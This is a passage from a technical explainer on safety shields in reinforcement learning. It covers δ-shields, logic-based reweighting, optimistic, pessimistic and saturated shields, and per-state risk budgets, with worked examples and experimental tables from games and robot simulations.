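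With the shield on, the four versions won almost equally often, and differences of this size can arise by chance in 1,000 games. In this game, shielded training made the agent safer and increased its reward while it learned, but adding the shield only after training worked about as well in the end.

Robots can become heavily dependent on a safety filter. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained simulated robots to reach their goals without colliding while a filter corrected their actions. When they removed the filter from robots trained with soft actor-critic, a standard method, 98% of episodes ended in a collision. They give two reasons. The learner overvalues unsafe proposals because it credits them with the good results of the actions that replaced them, a problem called action aliasing. The filter also prevents near-collisions,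 so the training data contains no examples of how to get out of one.

### Training an agent to do without the shield

Gadipudi and colleagues' method addresses both causes. The learner estimates values only for actions the robots executed. Software also generates situations in which a collision is close, uses the filter to find the right action in each, and trains the network to copy it. No robot has to enter these situations.

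Policies that observed only their local surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes when tested without the filter. A rival method, which trains with a filter and adds rewards for staying away from danger, collided in up to 44% of episodes under the same conditions. When the robots observed the whole scene, up to 8.3% of the new method's episodes in the most crowded setting ended in a collision.

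The paper also proves a bound for robots that control their velocity directly. The filter limits a robot's speed toward an obstacle's safety margin to a constant times the remaining distance. If the constant is 2 per second and the trained policy never exceeds the speed limit by more than 0.1 metres per second, the robot enters the margin by at most 0.1/2 = 0.05 metres, however long it runs. If the margin is wider than that, there is no collision. The training error limits the policy's average excess speed, but only in situations like those in training, so the made-up training situations have to cover what the robots will meet.

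Carr and colleagues trained agents with a shield for the first 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, then either removed it at once or kept it active with a probability that fell slowly from 1 to 0. The table shows the number of violations, averaged over six grid worlds, with at most one per episode.

| Training | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
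| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

If the shield is withdrawn gradually, the agent occasionally receives the penalty for an unsafe action while still completing most episodes successfully, whereas after a sudden removal it has to learn many of the dangers at once. Even gradual withdrawal gives up the safety guarantee and involves some violations during learning. Carr and colleagues recommend it for overly strict shields that forbid unfortunate but not critical events. Withdrawing the shield also makes the trained network easier to analyse formally, because the analysis no longer has to include the shield.

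Where violations are unacceptable, the shield has to stay in place after training, and training with it can still be worthwhile. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, report that adding a filter only after training often degrades performance because the controller has not learned to account for it. They tested several ways of including the filter in training, in simulation and on a small real drone, and found that this improved performance. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so a robot playing a competitive game learns tactics that rarely trigger it.

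Changing the shield after training can also reduce reward. If engineers replace a coarse shield with a more permissive one, the rule still holds, but the agent can now choose actions it has never tried. It may greatly overestimate the value of these actions, so it may need more training before it benefits from the extra freedom.

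## Limiting the risk of each action when outcomes are random

Because the safety game ignores probabilities, the shield can allow the agent almost no actions. Suppose the cliff car's brakes fail on one step in a thousand, and a failure leaves the speed unchanged. In the game, the environment can make the brakes fail every time, so a moving car is in a losing state at any distance from the edge. Only a parked car is guaranteed to stay safe, so the shield keeps it parked. But a car at speed 1 that starts braking 20 cells from the edge crashes only if its brakes fail at least ten times in a row, which has probability 10⁻³⁰.

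Engineers who know the outcome probabilities, at least roughly, can build a less restrictive shield. The model is then an MDP, and the shield compares the risks of the available actions.

### The risk of an action

An action's risk is the lowest probability of a later violation after taking it. "Lowest" means that the agent behaves as safely as possible from the next step on. Let V(s) be the lowest probability of a violation from state s, and P(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Then

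risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′), summed over all next states s′

V(s) = 1 if s violates the rule, and otherwise the smallest risk(s, a) of any action a

If the rule needs memory, each state also includes the state of the rule's automaton, as in the game.

The two equations depend on each other, and value iteration solves them in rounds. It starts with V = 1 in the violating states and V = 0 everywhere else. Each round recomputes every risk from the current V, then every V from the new risks. After k rounds, V(s) is the lowest probability of a violation within k steps. Probabilistic model checkers, programs that compute the probability that a property holds in an MDP, use value iteration or linear programming.

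Suppose each move of the cliff car slips with probability 0.1 and the brakes always work. Braking is again the safest action in every state. At speeds 0 and 1 the car can stop at once, so V is 0. At speed 2 and d = 2, a braking car moves one cell and survives with probability 0.9, or moves two cells and crashes with probability 0.1.

| V, the lowest probability of a crash | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 3 | d = 4 | d = 5 | d ≥ 6 |
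|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 2, after round 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed 3, after round 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed 2, after round 2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed 3, after round 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |

The third round changes nothing. The states with V above 0 are exactly the losing states of the safety game, but V also distinguishes a car that will certainly crash from one with a 1% chance of crashing.

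If the car accelerates from speed 2 at d = 7, it moves three cells with probability 0.9 and reaches d = 4 at speed 3, where V is 0.19. With probability 0.1 it moves four cells and reaches d = 3, where a crash is certain. The risk is 0.9 × 0.19 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.271. The same calculation at other distances gives the following values.

| Distance when accelerating at speed 2 | Risk |
|---|---|
| d = 7 | 0.271 |
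| d = 8 | 0.028 |
| d = 9 | 0.001 |
| d = 10 | 0 |

The classical shield blocks all of the first three, though many engineers would accept the risk at d = 9 but not the one at d = 7.

### The delta-shield

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields*, proposed comparing each action with the safest one available. For a number δ between 0 and 1, their δ-shield allows these actions:

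allowed(s) = {a : δ · risk(s, a) ≤ V(s)}

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows everything. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. The safest action is always allowed, so the agent always has something it can do, even where every action carries some risk and no classical shield exists.

A fixed limit λ on the risk of each action may rule out every action in a state. When this happens, the shield in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* falls back on the safest action.

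If some action in a state has zero risk, V(s) is 0 and the condition becomes δ · risk(s, a) ≤ 0. For any δ > 0, the shield therefore blocks every risky action in that state, however small the risk. At speed 2 and d = 9, coasting and braking have zero risk, so the δ-shield blocks accelerating, as the classical shield does. It also keeps the car with unreliable brakes parked, because standing still has zero risk.

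Where V(s) is high, the same formula can allow very risky actions. Suppose a car starts at speed 2 and d = 2. Braking has a risk of 0.1, and coasting makes a crash certain. With δ = 0.1, the shield allows coasting, because 0.1 × 1 ≤ 0.1.

An additive δ-shield, a variant that Heck and colleagues include in their experiments, limits the difference between the risks instead of their ratio. In its simplest form it allows an action if

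risk(s, a) ≤ V(s) + δ

Here a larger δ makes the shield more permissive. The car may accelerate from speed 2 at d = 9 with δ = 0.01, and at d = 8 with δ = 0.05. At d = 2, neither value lets it coast over the edge. Jansen and colleagues describe their threshold as a limit on how much an action may increase the probability of a violation, which fits this version, but their definition is the multiplicative one. Anyone reusing a published δ therefore has to check which formula it belongs to.

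Heck and colleagues say that δ is hard to tune. They apply the multiplicative test to the agent's whole mix of actions rather than to each action separately. If an additive shield with δ = 0.05 does the same, an agent at d = 7 fails the test if it accelerates with certainty, but passes if it accelerates with probability 0.1 and otherwise coasts, which has an average risk of 0.0271.

In either form, an action's risk is calculated by assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards, but the shield does not enforce this. The agent can take one small allowed risk after another, so the risk of a whole run can be far larger than δ. Limiting that risk requires a different kind of shield.

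Jansen and colleagues discuss the opposite assumption, that the agent will make the worst possible decisions later. A limit on the risk calculated this way would hold whatever the agent did next. But an agent making the worst decisions would drive the car off the cliff from any distance, so every action has a risk of 1 and the shield would block them all.

### Looking a fixed number of steps ahead

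Jansen and colleagues count only violations within the next ten steps. In their examples, such as a maze full of ghosts, the probability of an eventual violation is often 1 whatever the agent does. If they counted eventual violations, every action would then be equally safe, and a δ-shield would block nothing. A short horizon also limits the buildup of model errors and keeps the computation small.

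As in the safety game, a horizon that is too short makes dangerous actions look safe. The risk of accelerating from speed 2 at d = 7 is 0 over one step, 0.01 over two and 0.271 over three.

A horizon can also make the multiplicative formula less strict, because dangers beyond it count as zero. With a ten-step horizon, the car with unreliable brakes may leave its parking place at d = 21, because even if the brakes keep failing, it can't cover more than 20 cells at speed 1 in that time.

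### Pac-Man and a warehouse

Jansen and colleagues tested the δ-shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. Their shield needs probabilities for the ghosts' moves, which they estimated by watching the ghosts in small mazes. To save data, they divided Pac-Man's positions into zones relative to the ghost, such as near or far and north or south, and counted the ghost's moves for each zone. If a ghost at a junction turned north in 30 of 40 observations with Pac-Man near and to the north, the model gives that move a probability of 0.75. The model can also be used in larger mazes. It assumes that a ghost reacts the same way to every position in a zone and that its behaviour does not change over time.

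The shield's model contains the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts and whose turn it is. It leaves out the dots, which matter only for the score. Each dot is either present or gone, so each one doubles the number of states in the full game. For the classic maze, the shield's model has about 10¹² states and the full game about 10⁵⁰.

Even 10¹² states are too many to check at once. The shield never blocks the safest action, so it doesn't change the lowest achievable risks, and the software can treat each decision separately. For each decision, the software models only the next ten steps, leaves out ghosts that are too far away to matter, and runs the model checker Storm on the resulting model of roughly a million states.

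It also computes the risk from each ghost separately and combines the results as if the collisions were independent. This can underestimate the combined risk. For example, Pac-Man in a corridor with a ghost at each end could escape either ghost alone, but not both.

The learner was a simple Q-learning agent that observed three features: the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent, and whether a ghost was one step away. It gained 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 when a ghost caught it. The table covers its 300 training games in each maze, and the computation times are for a single processor thread.

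| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Games won without shield | Games won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 10 minutes | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 18 minutes | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1 hour | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 5.5 hours | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but its effect on winning shrank as ghosts were added. In the largest maze, the agent won no games with or without it. The score there was higher because the shield often rescued Pac-Man, though he was eventually caught. Jansen and colleagues explain that with three or four ghosts, a ten-step horizon is too short to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded before he can finish the game. The unshielded agent was also a weak baseline, and 300 games do not show how well it would do with more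 training.

In the second test, a fork-lift truck had to collect packages in a warehouse and bring them to the exit without hitting other trucks. Many corridors were too narrow for two trucks to pass, and the area near the exit was the most crowded. Jansen and colleagues switched the shield on only at the crossings closest to the exit.

| Shielded crossings | Average score | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
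| 0 | −186 | 16% |
| 2 | −27.6 | 31% |
| 4 | 303 | 59% |
| 8 | 420 | 71% |

Shielding more than eight crossings had very little further effect. When the dangerous places are few and known, engineers can save most of the computation by shielding only those.

### Loosening the shield when the agent is stuck

A shield that blocks every slightly risky route may leave Pac-Man circling in a safe corner. Jansen and colleagues prevent this with iterative weakening. If the agent stops making progress towards its goal, the software lowers δ by a small amount ε, which can allow additional actions. As soon as the agent makes progress again, δ returns to its former value. The risks are already in a table, so changing δ requires no new model checking.

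With the multiplicative formula, this works only where every action has some risk. If Pac-Man can stay where he is without any risk within the horizon, lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.1 allows no additional actions, and lowering it to 0 allows every action, including a step into a ghost. With the additive formula, the shield can be loosened gradually by raising δ.

### Computing risks during operation

Computing a shield before the run wastes hours on states the agent never visits, and a new maze requires the whole computation again. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* computes the shield during the run, in the time between decisions, since many agents do not decide at every step. A robot in a corridor, for example, has no choice to make until it reaches the next crossing.

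In the study's two-player *Snake* game, the procedure runs as follows:

1. When the agent's snake enters a corridor, the software starts building a model of the near future. The snake travels to the next crossing while the opponent may take any route, each with its probability.
2. From that crossing, the model continues for a fixed number of steps, the horizon.
3. Storm computes the risk of a collision for each corridor the snake could take at the crossing.
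4. When the snake arrives, the shield blocks the corridors whose risk is too high.

The risks in step 3 are averages over everything the opponent might do in the meantime. For example, if the opponent has a 0.1 probability of taking a route that makes turning left fatal, and turning left is otherwise harmless, the risk of turning left is 0.1. Once the opponent has chosen a route, the risk is either 1 or 0, and the software recomputes it if time remains. A corridor with zero risk needs no update because it is safe whatever the opponent does.

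The time for one computation grows exponentially with the horizon. In 200 measurements for each setting, every computation with a horizon of up to 17 steps took less than a second. At 20 steps, the average was below one second and the longest computation took about three seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded ten seconds, which might suit a factory where each task takes minutes. The length of the snakes hardly affected the computation time, although the number of possible game positions grows exponentially with it.

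With a horizon of 15 steps, a simple Q-learning agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won 96 of 100 games with its shield still on, while the agent trained without a shield won 54.

The computation may not finish before the agent reaches the next decision point, so the method suits only agents that can wait. It also helps little when every step is a decision, because this leaves no time to compute between decisions and makes the models very large. The study recommends a horizon longer than the distance between neighbouring decision points.

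### Reweighting instead of blocking

The shields so far still make a yes-or-no decision about each action. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, instead multiply each action's probability by its probability of being safe. If π is the agent's policy and π⁺ the shielded one, then

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / P(safe | s)

The denominator, P(safe | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a), is the probability that an action sampled from the policy is safe. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If every action is either completely safe or completely unsafe, the formula gives the same result as masking.

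For the cliff car at speed 2 and d = 7, "safe" means 1 minus the risk, and the policy network is the one from the discussion of masking.

| Action | Probability of being safe | Network alone | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.729 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Coast | 1 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| Brake | 1 | 0.1 | 0.12 |

Reweighting lowers the risk of the next choice from 0.163 to 0.142. An additive δ-shield with δ = 0.05 would have reduced it to 0. Yang and colleagues prove that reweighting never makes a policy less safe in any state. Let X be the safety of an action drawn from the original policy π. Then π is safe with probability E[X], and the reweighted policy is safe with probability E[X²]/E[X], which is at least as high because E[X²] ≥ E[X]². The proof does not establish how much safer the reweighted policy is.

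The method requires less knowledge than specifying a full MDP. Users write a few rules in ProbLog, a programming language for logic with probabilities, and neural networks estimate the facts in those rules from images. In one example, the network estimates a 0.8 probability that an obstacle is ahead, and a rule gives a 0.9 probability of a crash if the car accelerates into it. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. A shield that only blocks or allows actions would first have to round the 0.8 up to 1.

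Because the formula is differentiable, the learner can update the network through the shield. This avoids the mismatch between a shield that picks actions and an update that doesn't account for the shield. With perfect safety information, the method keeps the convergence guarantee of ordinary policy-gradient learning. When safety is uncertain, some dangerous but rewarding actions remain possible, so Yang and colleagues also add a penalty of −α log P(safe | s), calculated for the shielded policy. Values of α between 0.1 and 1 generally worked best. With noisy sensors, α = 5 gave lower returns and more violations than α = 1 in all six test settings.

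Those six settings were two versions each of a grid with stationary fires, a grid with moving fires, and a car-racing game. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps with five random seeds. The rejecting shield used the same rules and sensors but blocked actions outright. The table averages the results over all six settings, using scales that Yang and colleagues normalised for each game.

| Agent | Violations, perfect sensors | Violations, noisy sensors | Return, perfect sensors | Return, noisy sensors |
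|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield or sensors | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rejecting shield | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Reweighting with penalty | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Some violations remained even with perfect sensors, which shows how much safety depends on the rules. In the racing game, the sensors reported grass next to the car but not the car's momentum, and the rejecting shield led to more violations than no shield. Reweighting worked better there, partly because the agent could still learn from its mistakes.

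Looking further ahead reduced violations in the grid with moving fires. The normalised number of violations fell from 0.82 with rules that covered one step to 0.65 with two steps and 0.57 with three, and the return rose slightly. But the time to evaluate the rules rose from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds, and it reached 27 seconds with four steps.

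## Bounding the total risk of a whole run

A δ-shield limits the risk of each action, but these risks accumulate over a run. If every step carries a 1% risk of a violation, an agent gets through 100 steps without one with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, so the risk of the whole run is about 63%. After 500 steps it is above 99%. Engineers usually care about the risk of the whole run, such as the probability that a drone crashes during a delivery.

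Designers can set a risk threshold ν, the highest acceptable probability of a violation over a whole run. The simplest way to enforce ν is to divide it among the steps, as *RECREG* does. Its shield lets the learner act at step t only if a safe backup policy could take over afterwards with a risk of at most εₜ. Otherwise the backup policy acts. The total risk stays within ν if the backup policy's risk from the start is at most ν and ε₀, ε₁, ε₂, … add up to at most ν.

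Dividing a 1% threshold equally over a run of 100 steps allows a risk of 0.01% per step. If the run has no fixed length, the shares have to shrink over time. If each share is half the one before, starting with 0.5%, the tenth is only about 0.001%. An agent that meets its one worthwhile risk at step 50 then has almost no allowance left for it. A better shield would track the risks the agent has actually taken.

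### Two shortcuts

A δ-shield keeps no such record. In an example from Heck and colleagues, the agent passes through three states in a row. In each of the first two, it can take a shortcut that causes a violation with probability 0.1 or a detour with no risk. In the third state, a violation occurs with probability 0.1 whatever the agent does. The threshold is 0.2.

The lowest possible risk is 0.1 from any of the three states. Taking the shortcut in either of the first two states raises this to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. One shortcut is acceptable, but two bring the total to 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271. A δ-shield with δ = 0.5 allows both, because 0.5 × 0.19 is less than 0.1. With δ above 0.53, it blocks both. If the agent always proposes the shortcut, no value of δ lets it take exactly one, because the risks being compared are the same in both states.

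A shield that uses the multiplicative formula can even let the risk exceed the threshold in a single step, because it allows very risky actions wherever the safest one is risky too. Heck and colleagues construct an MDP in which this happens for every δ and every threshold strictly between 0 and 1. They also construct a case in which the shield blocks an action although no policy could exceed the threshold.

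### The impossibility theorem

The classical shield, which has a threshold of zero, makes every policy safe and leaves every safe policy unchanged. Heck and colleagues prove that for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, there are MDPs in which no shield can make every policy acceptable while leaving every acceptable policy unchanged.

Their proof uses only five states. From the start state, a fair coin flip sends the agent to "heads" or "tails". In either state, the agent can take a careful action, which leads to a safe end state, or a fatal one, which violates the rule and leads to a fatal end state. The threshold is 0.5.

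| Policy | After heads | After tails | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fatal | Fatal | 1 |
| B | Fatal | Careful | 0.5 |
| C | Careful | Fatal | 0.5 |

A shield that makes every policy acceptable has to change policy A's choice after heads or after tails. If it changes the choice after heads, it also changes policy B's, because B has done exactly the same up to that point. If it changes the choice after tails, it also changes policy C's for the same reason. B and C were already acceptable, so every shield that makes A acceptable interferes with at least one acceptable policy.

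The same argument works for other thresholds if the probabilities are changed. For a threshold of 0.1, the first step can lead to heads with probability 0.05, to tails with probability 0.05, directly to a violation with probability 0.05, and otherwise to safety. Policy A then has a total risk of 0.15, and B and C each have 0.1.

The difficulty arises because the total risk depends on both branches, but the shield receives only the history of the run and the probabilities of the agent's possible next actions, not what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. With a threshold of zero, the shield can judge each branch separately, because a fatal action in either one already makes the total risk too high.

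### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

A shield that evaluates a policy from one branch can treat the risk on the other branches as either the lowest or the highest possible. Heck and colleagues define a shield for each case.

The optimistic shield adds up how much risk the agent has taken beyond what was necessary. If sₖ is the state at step k and dₖ is the agent's mix of actions there, the incurred risk is

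Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (risk(sₖ, dₖ) − V(sₖ)), summed over all steps so far

V is again the lowest achievable risk, risk(s, d) is the average risk of the actions in the mix, and Pr is the probability, seen from the start, that the run reaches this point. Because of this weighting, a risky choice in an unlikely branch adds little to the incurred risk. The shield allows the agent's choice as long as the incurred risk is at most ν − V(s₀), the difference between the threshold and the lowest achievable risk from the start state s₀. Otherwise, it allows only the safest actions.

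In the example with the shortcuts, the slack is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first shortcut adds 0.19 − 0.1 = 0.09, which is within the slack. The second would add 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081 and bring the sum to 0.171, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield adds up how much danger the agent has ruled out. Let Vmax(s) be the highest probability of a violation from s, which a deliberately reckless agent would reach, and let riskmax(s, d) be the same probability after one step with the mix d. The incurred safety is

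Σ Pr(history up to step k) · (Vmax(sₖ) − riskmax(sₖ, dₖ)), summed over all steps so far

The shield allows only the safest actions until this sum reaches Vmax(s₀) − ν. In the shortcut example, the sum has to reach 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The shield blocks the first shortcut because taking it would add nothing to the sum. Taking the detour instead lowers the worst-case risk from 0.271 to 0.19, which adds 0.081 to the sum. This is more than the required 0.071, so the agent may then take the second shortcut.

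| Shield, for an agent that always proposes the shortcut | First shortcut | Second shortcut | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | Allowed | Allowed | 0.271 |
| Optimistic | Allowed | Blocked | 0.19 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Allowed | 0.19 |
| Safest actions only | Blocked | Blocked | 0.1 |

Here the optimistic shield keeps the total risk within the threshold, because a run can only continue or end in a violation, so the sum covers everything the agent does. With the coin, the total can exceed the threshold. A fatal action after heads adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the slack. A fatal action after tails also adds 0.5, but to the separate sum of a different run. The shield therefore leaves policy A unchanged, with a total risk of 1.

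In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with an acceptable policy, but it guarantees safety only weakly. Along any single run, the choices it allows are ones that some acceptable policy could have made. The pessimistic shield makes every policy acceptable but only weakly limits interference. It changes a choice only if some unacceptable policy could have behaved the same way so far.

A shield can meet that weak guarantee and still interfere a great deal. With the coin, the pessimistic shield blocks every fatal action, even one taken with probability 0.1, because the agent might take a fatal action in the other branch. With the cliff car, Vmax is 1 everywhere because a reckless driver can always crash, so the incurred safety stays at 0 and the shield allows only the safest actions.

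### Saturated shields

Between these two are the saturated shields. A saturated shield makes every policy acceptable, and it could not allow any additional policy without losing this property. With the coin, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only after heads, so policy B passes unchanged. Another allows it only after tails, so policy C passes unchanged. For any r between 0 and 1, the shield that allows the fatal action with probability at most r after heads and at most 1 − r after tails is saturated. The total risk it permits is 0.5r + 0.5(1 − r) = 0.5.

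There are infinitely many such shields, and none of them allows everything another one does, so someone has to choose one, which was never necessary with the classical shield. Heck and colleagues prove that at least one saturated shield exists for every MDP and every threshold. They also show that the optimistic shield allows exactly what at least one saturated shield allows, and that the pessimistic shield allows only what every saturated shield allows.

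An existence proof doesn't say how to compute such a shield. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from recorded choices, each with the history that led to it:

1. Start with the shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take the next recorded choice and add it to the shield, together with the earlier choices that lead to it.
3. Compute the highest total risk of any policy that the enlarged shield would allow.
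4. Keep the addition if this risk is at most ν. Otherwise discard it.

In the coin example, suppose the log first records a fatal action after heads. Adding it gives a highest total risk of 0.5, so the software keeps it. Adding a fatal action after tails would raise the total to 1, so the software discards it. If the log recorded the tails action first, the software would keep that one and discard the heads action. Each shield along the way makes every policy acceptable, and its decisions on the recorded choices match those of some saturated shield. But a useless choice early in the log can use up risk that a useful later choice needs. Heck and colleagues suggest filtering the early additions with a second shield.

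The offline version of this procedure needs a log before the agent starts, but the online version doesn't. In the first episode, the shield allows only the safest actions and records what the agent proposes. After each episode, the software runs the four steps on the new proposals, and the enlarged shield applies from the next episode. The shield therefore refuses a risky choice the first time the agent proposes it, even if plenty of the allowed risk remains.

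Enlarging the shield in the middle of an episode, without waiting for it to end, can break the bound on total risk, as the coin example shows. Suppose the agent always proposes the fatal action. If the coin lands on heads, adding "fatal after heads" to the shield gives a total risk of 0.5, which is acceptable. If it lands on tails, adding "fatal after tails" also gives 0.5. The agent then takes the fatal action in both cases, so its total risk is 1. To prevent this, the actions allowed after heads and after tails must both be fixed before the coin lands.

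### How much freedom the shields leave

Heck and colleagues compared the shields in four environments: a corridor with slippery cells and a pit, a power manager that serves requests before its battery runs out, and a small and a large drone delivery task. The models had between 15 and about 87,000 states. In each environment they used a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random, and set three thresholds. Episodes lasted 50 steps, and the offline shields were built from one million steps of the agent's behaviour.

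The table shows the share of the greedy agent's choices that the shield allowed at a threshold of 0.2, with the resulting total risk in brackets.

| Environment | No shield | Safest actions only | Additive δ-shield | Offline shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 100% (0.125) | 2% (0) | 74% (0.125) | 97% (0.125) | 94% (0.125) |
| Power manager | 100% (0.479) | 77% (0) | 100% (0.479) | 91% (0.097) | 87% (0.062) |
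| Small drone task | 100% (0.240) | 21% (0) | 100% (0.240) | 66% (0.200) | 54% (0.160) |
| Large drone task | 100% (0.912) | 16% (0) | 92% (0.139) | 74% (0.200) | 73% (0.197) |

The additive δ-shield's formula does not ensure that risk stays within the threshold, and the shield exceeded it in 12 of the 36 combinations of environment, agent and threshold. For the power manager, it allowed every choice at all three thresholds, including 0.01, where the greedy agent's risk was 0.479. When it stayed within the threshold, it was sometimes more permissive than the constructed shields, as in the large drone task.

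Every environment has a policy with zero risk, so the multiplicative δ-shield behaved the same as the classical shield. The pessimistic shield also allowed little beyond the safest actions. The optimistic shield let the greedy agent reach a risk of 0.586 in the large drone task.

The constructed shields need data about choices the agent will make again. In the small drone task, they allowed the random agent no more than the classical shield did at any threshold, probably because a random agent rarely repeats a history. Heck and colleagues also built memoryless shields, which decide from the current state alone. In the same task, these raised the share of the random agent's choices allowed from 72% to 81% at a threshold of 0.2. In many other cases they were much stricter, because they cannot track whether the agent has already used up its allowed risk.

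All three shields were fast. With the greedy agent on one processor core, the classical shield answered 2,200 to 2,900 queries per second, the offline shield 1,600 to 2,300, and the online shield 700 to 1,800, including the time to simulate the environment. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer, but its average query still took less than 4 milliseconds with 200 steps. Memory overhead stayed below 500 megabytes. These results are for small environments whose transition probabilities the software knows exactly.

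### A budget for the agent to divide

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around the choice between saturated shields by leaving it to the learner. Each state carries a risk budget b, the highest probability of a violation that the agent may still incur from there. The run starts with b = ν. At each step, the agent chooses its mix of actions and also a budget b(s′) for every state s′ that might come next. The shield enforces two conditions:

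- The next budgets, averaged over what may happen, must not exceed the current one: Σ π(a) · P(s′ | s, a) · b(s′) ≤ b, summed over all actions a and next states s′.
- No budget may be lower than the minimal risk of its state, V(s′). A violating state always has a budget of 1.

For the coin with a threshold of 0.5, the agent has to assign its two budgets before the toss, and their average cannot exceed 0.5.

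| Budget after heads | Budget after tails | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Take the fatal action after heads, but not after tails |
| 0 | 1 | Take the fatal action after tails, but not after heads |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Take the fatal action with probability up to 0.5 in either state |
| 1 | 1 | Nothing, because the average is 1 and the shield rejects the division |

The budget can rise during a run. In the first row, it goes from 0.5 to 1 when the coin lands on heads, and the drop to 0 after tails offsets this increase.

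With the two shortcuts, the agent starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the first one, the violating state uses 0.1 × 1 of that, so the next budget can be at most (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 ≈ 0.111. Taking the second shortcut with certainty would require a budget of 0.19. The agent can still take it with a probability of about 12%, since 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.09 ≈ 0.111, which brings its total risk to exactly 0.2. If it takes the detour first, the budget stays at 0.2, which is enough for the second shortcut.

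If the threshold is 0, every later budget must also be 0. The agent may then take only actions that keep the risk at 0, so the method reduces to the classical shield, apart from small differences.

### Why the budgets hold

The safety theorem states that, in the shielded MDP, every policy that chooses actions based on the current state and budget has a total risk of at most ν. This includes untrained policies, so the bound holds throughout training.

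The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that the probability of a violation from any state is at most that state's budget. This always holds for a violating state, whose budget is 1. From a safe state, the probability of a violation within zero steps is 0, which is no more than its budget. Suppose the bound holds for n steps in every state. From a safe state, the probability of a violation within n + 1 steps is the average of the n-step probabilities over the possible next states, so it is at most the average of the next budgets. By the first condition, that average is at most the current budget. The bound therefore holds for any number of steps, and at the start state the budget is ν.

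The argument fails if a state's budget is lower than the minimal risk the agent can achieve there. Ordinary value iteration approaches the minimal risk from below, so stopping it early causes this error. For the cliff car at speed 3 and three cells from the edge, the first round gave a risk of 0.1, and the second raised it to 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use interval iteration, which also computes an upper bound U on the minimal risk and stops when U is close enough. The shield uses U in place of V. Every state must also have an action whose average U over the next states is at most the U of the current state, which guarantees that the agent always has a legal choice.

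By the second theorem, the best policy in the shielded MDP earns as much reward as the best acceptable policy of the original MDP if the shield uses the exact minimal risks. This holds because any acceptable policy can declare, for each possible next state, its actual probability of a later violation. These numbers satisfy both conditions, so the shielded MDP contains a version of the policy with the same reward. If the shield uses an upper bound U instead of the exact values, the best reward approaches the optimum as U approaches V, provided that some policy has a total risk strictly below the threshold.

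The comparison includes policies that remember the past. This matters because the best acceptable policy may need memory when the reward is discounted but the risk is not. The budget provides that memory as one number per state.

### Why the theorem still stands

This shield leaves policies B and C unchanged but changes A, which seems to be what Heck and colleagues proved impossible. In their setting, however, the shield receives only a proposal for the branch that happened, while here the agent has to declare its budgets for heads and tails before the toss. B declares 1 and 0, and C declares 0 and 1. A would have to declare 1 and 1, which the shield rejects. After heads, the shield can tell A and B apart because their declarations differed.

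Dividing the coin's budget into r after heads and 1 − r after tails permits exactly what the saturated shield with parameter r permits. In the method of Heck and colleagues, the order of the log determines r, whereas with budgets the learner chooses r, guided by the reward. Suppose the fatal action earns 2 after heads and 10 after tails, and the careful action earns nothing. A constructed shield whose log began with heads allows an average reward of 1. An agent that divides the budget itself can learn to save all of it for tails and earn 5 on average.

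This makes it harder to shield an existing policy, because a network that was trained elsewhere outputs actions without budgets. Engineers could compute the budgets from the policy's probability of a violation in every state, as in the proof of the second theorem, but they would need the whole policy as well as the model. Without this information, the impossibility theorem applies again, and they have to use a shield that sometimes blocks an acceptable policy. The constructed shields are meant for this case.

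### Training with a budget

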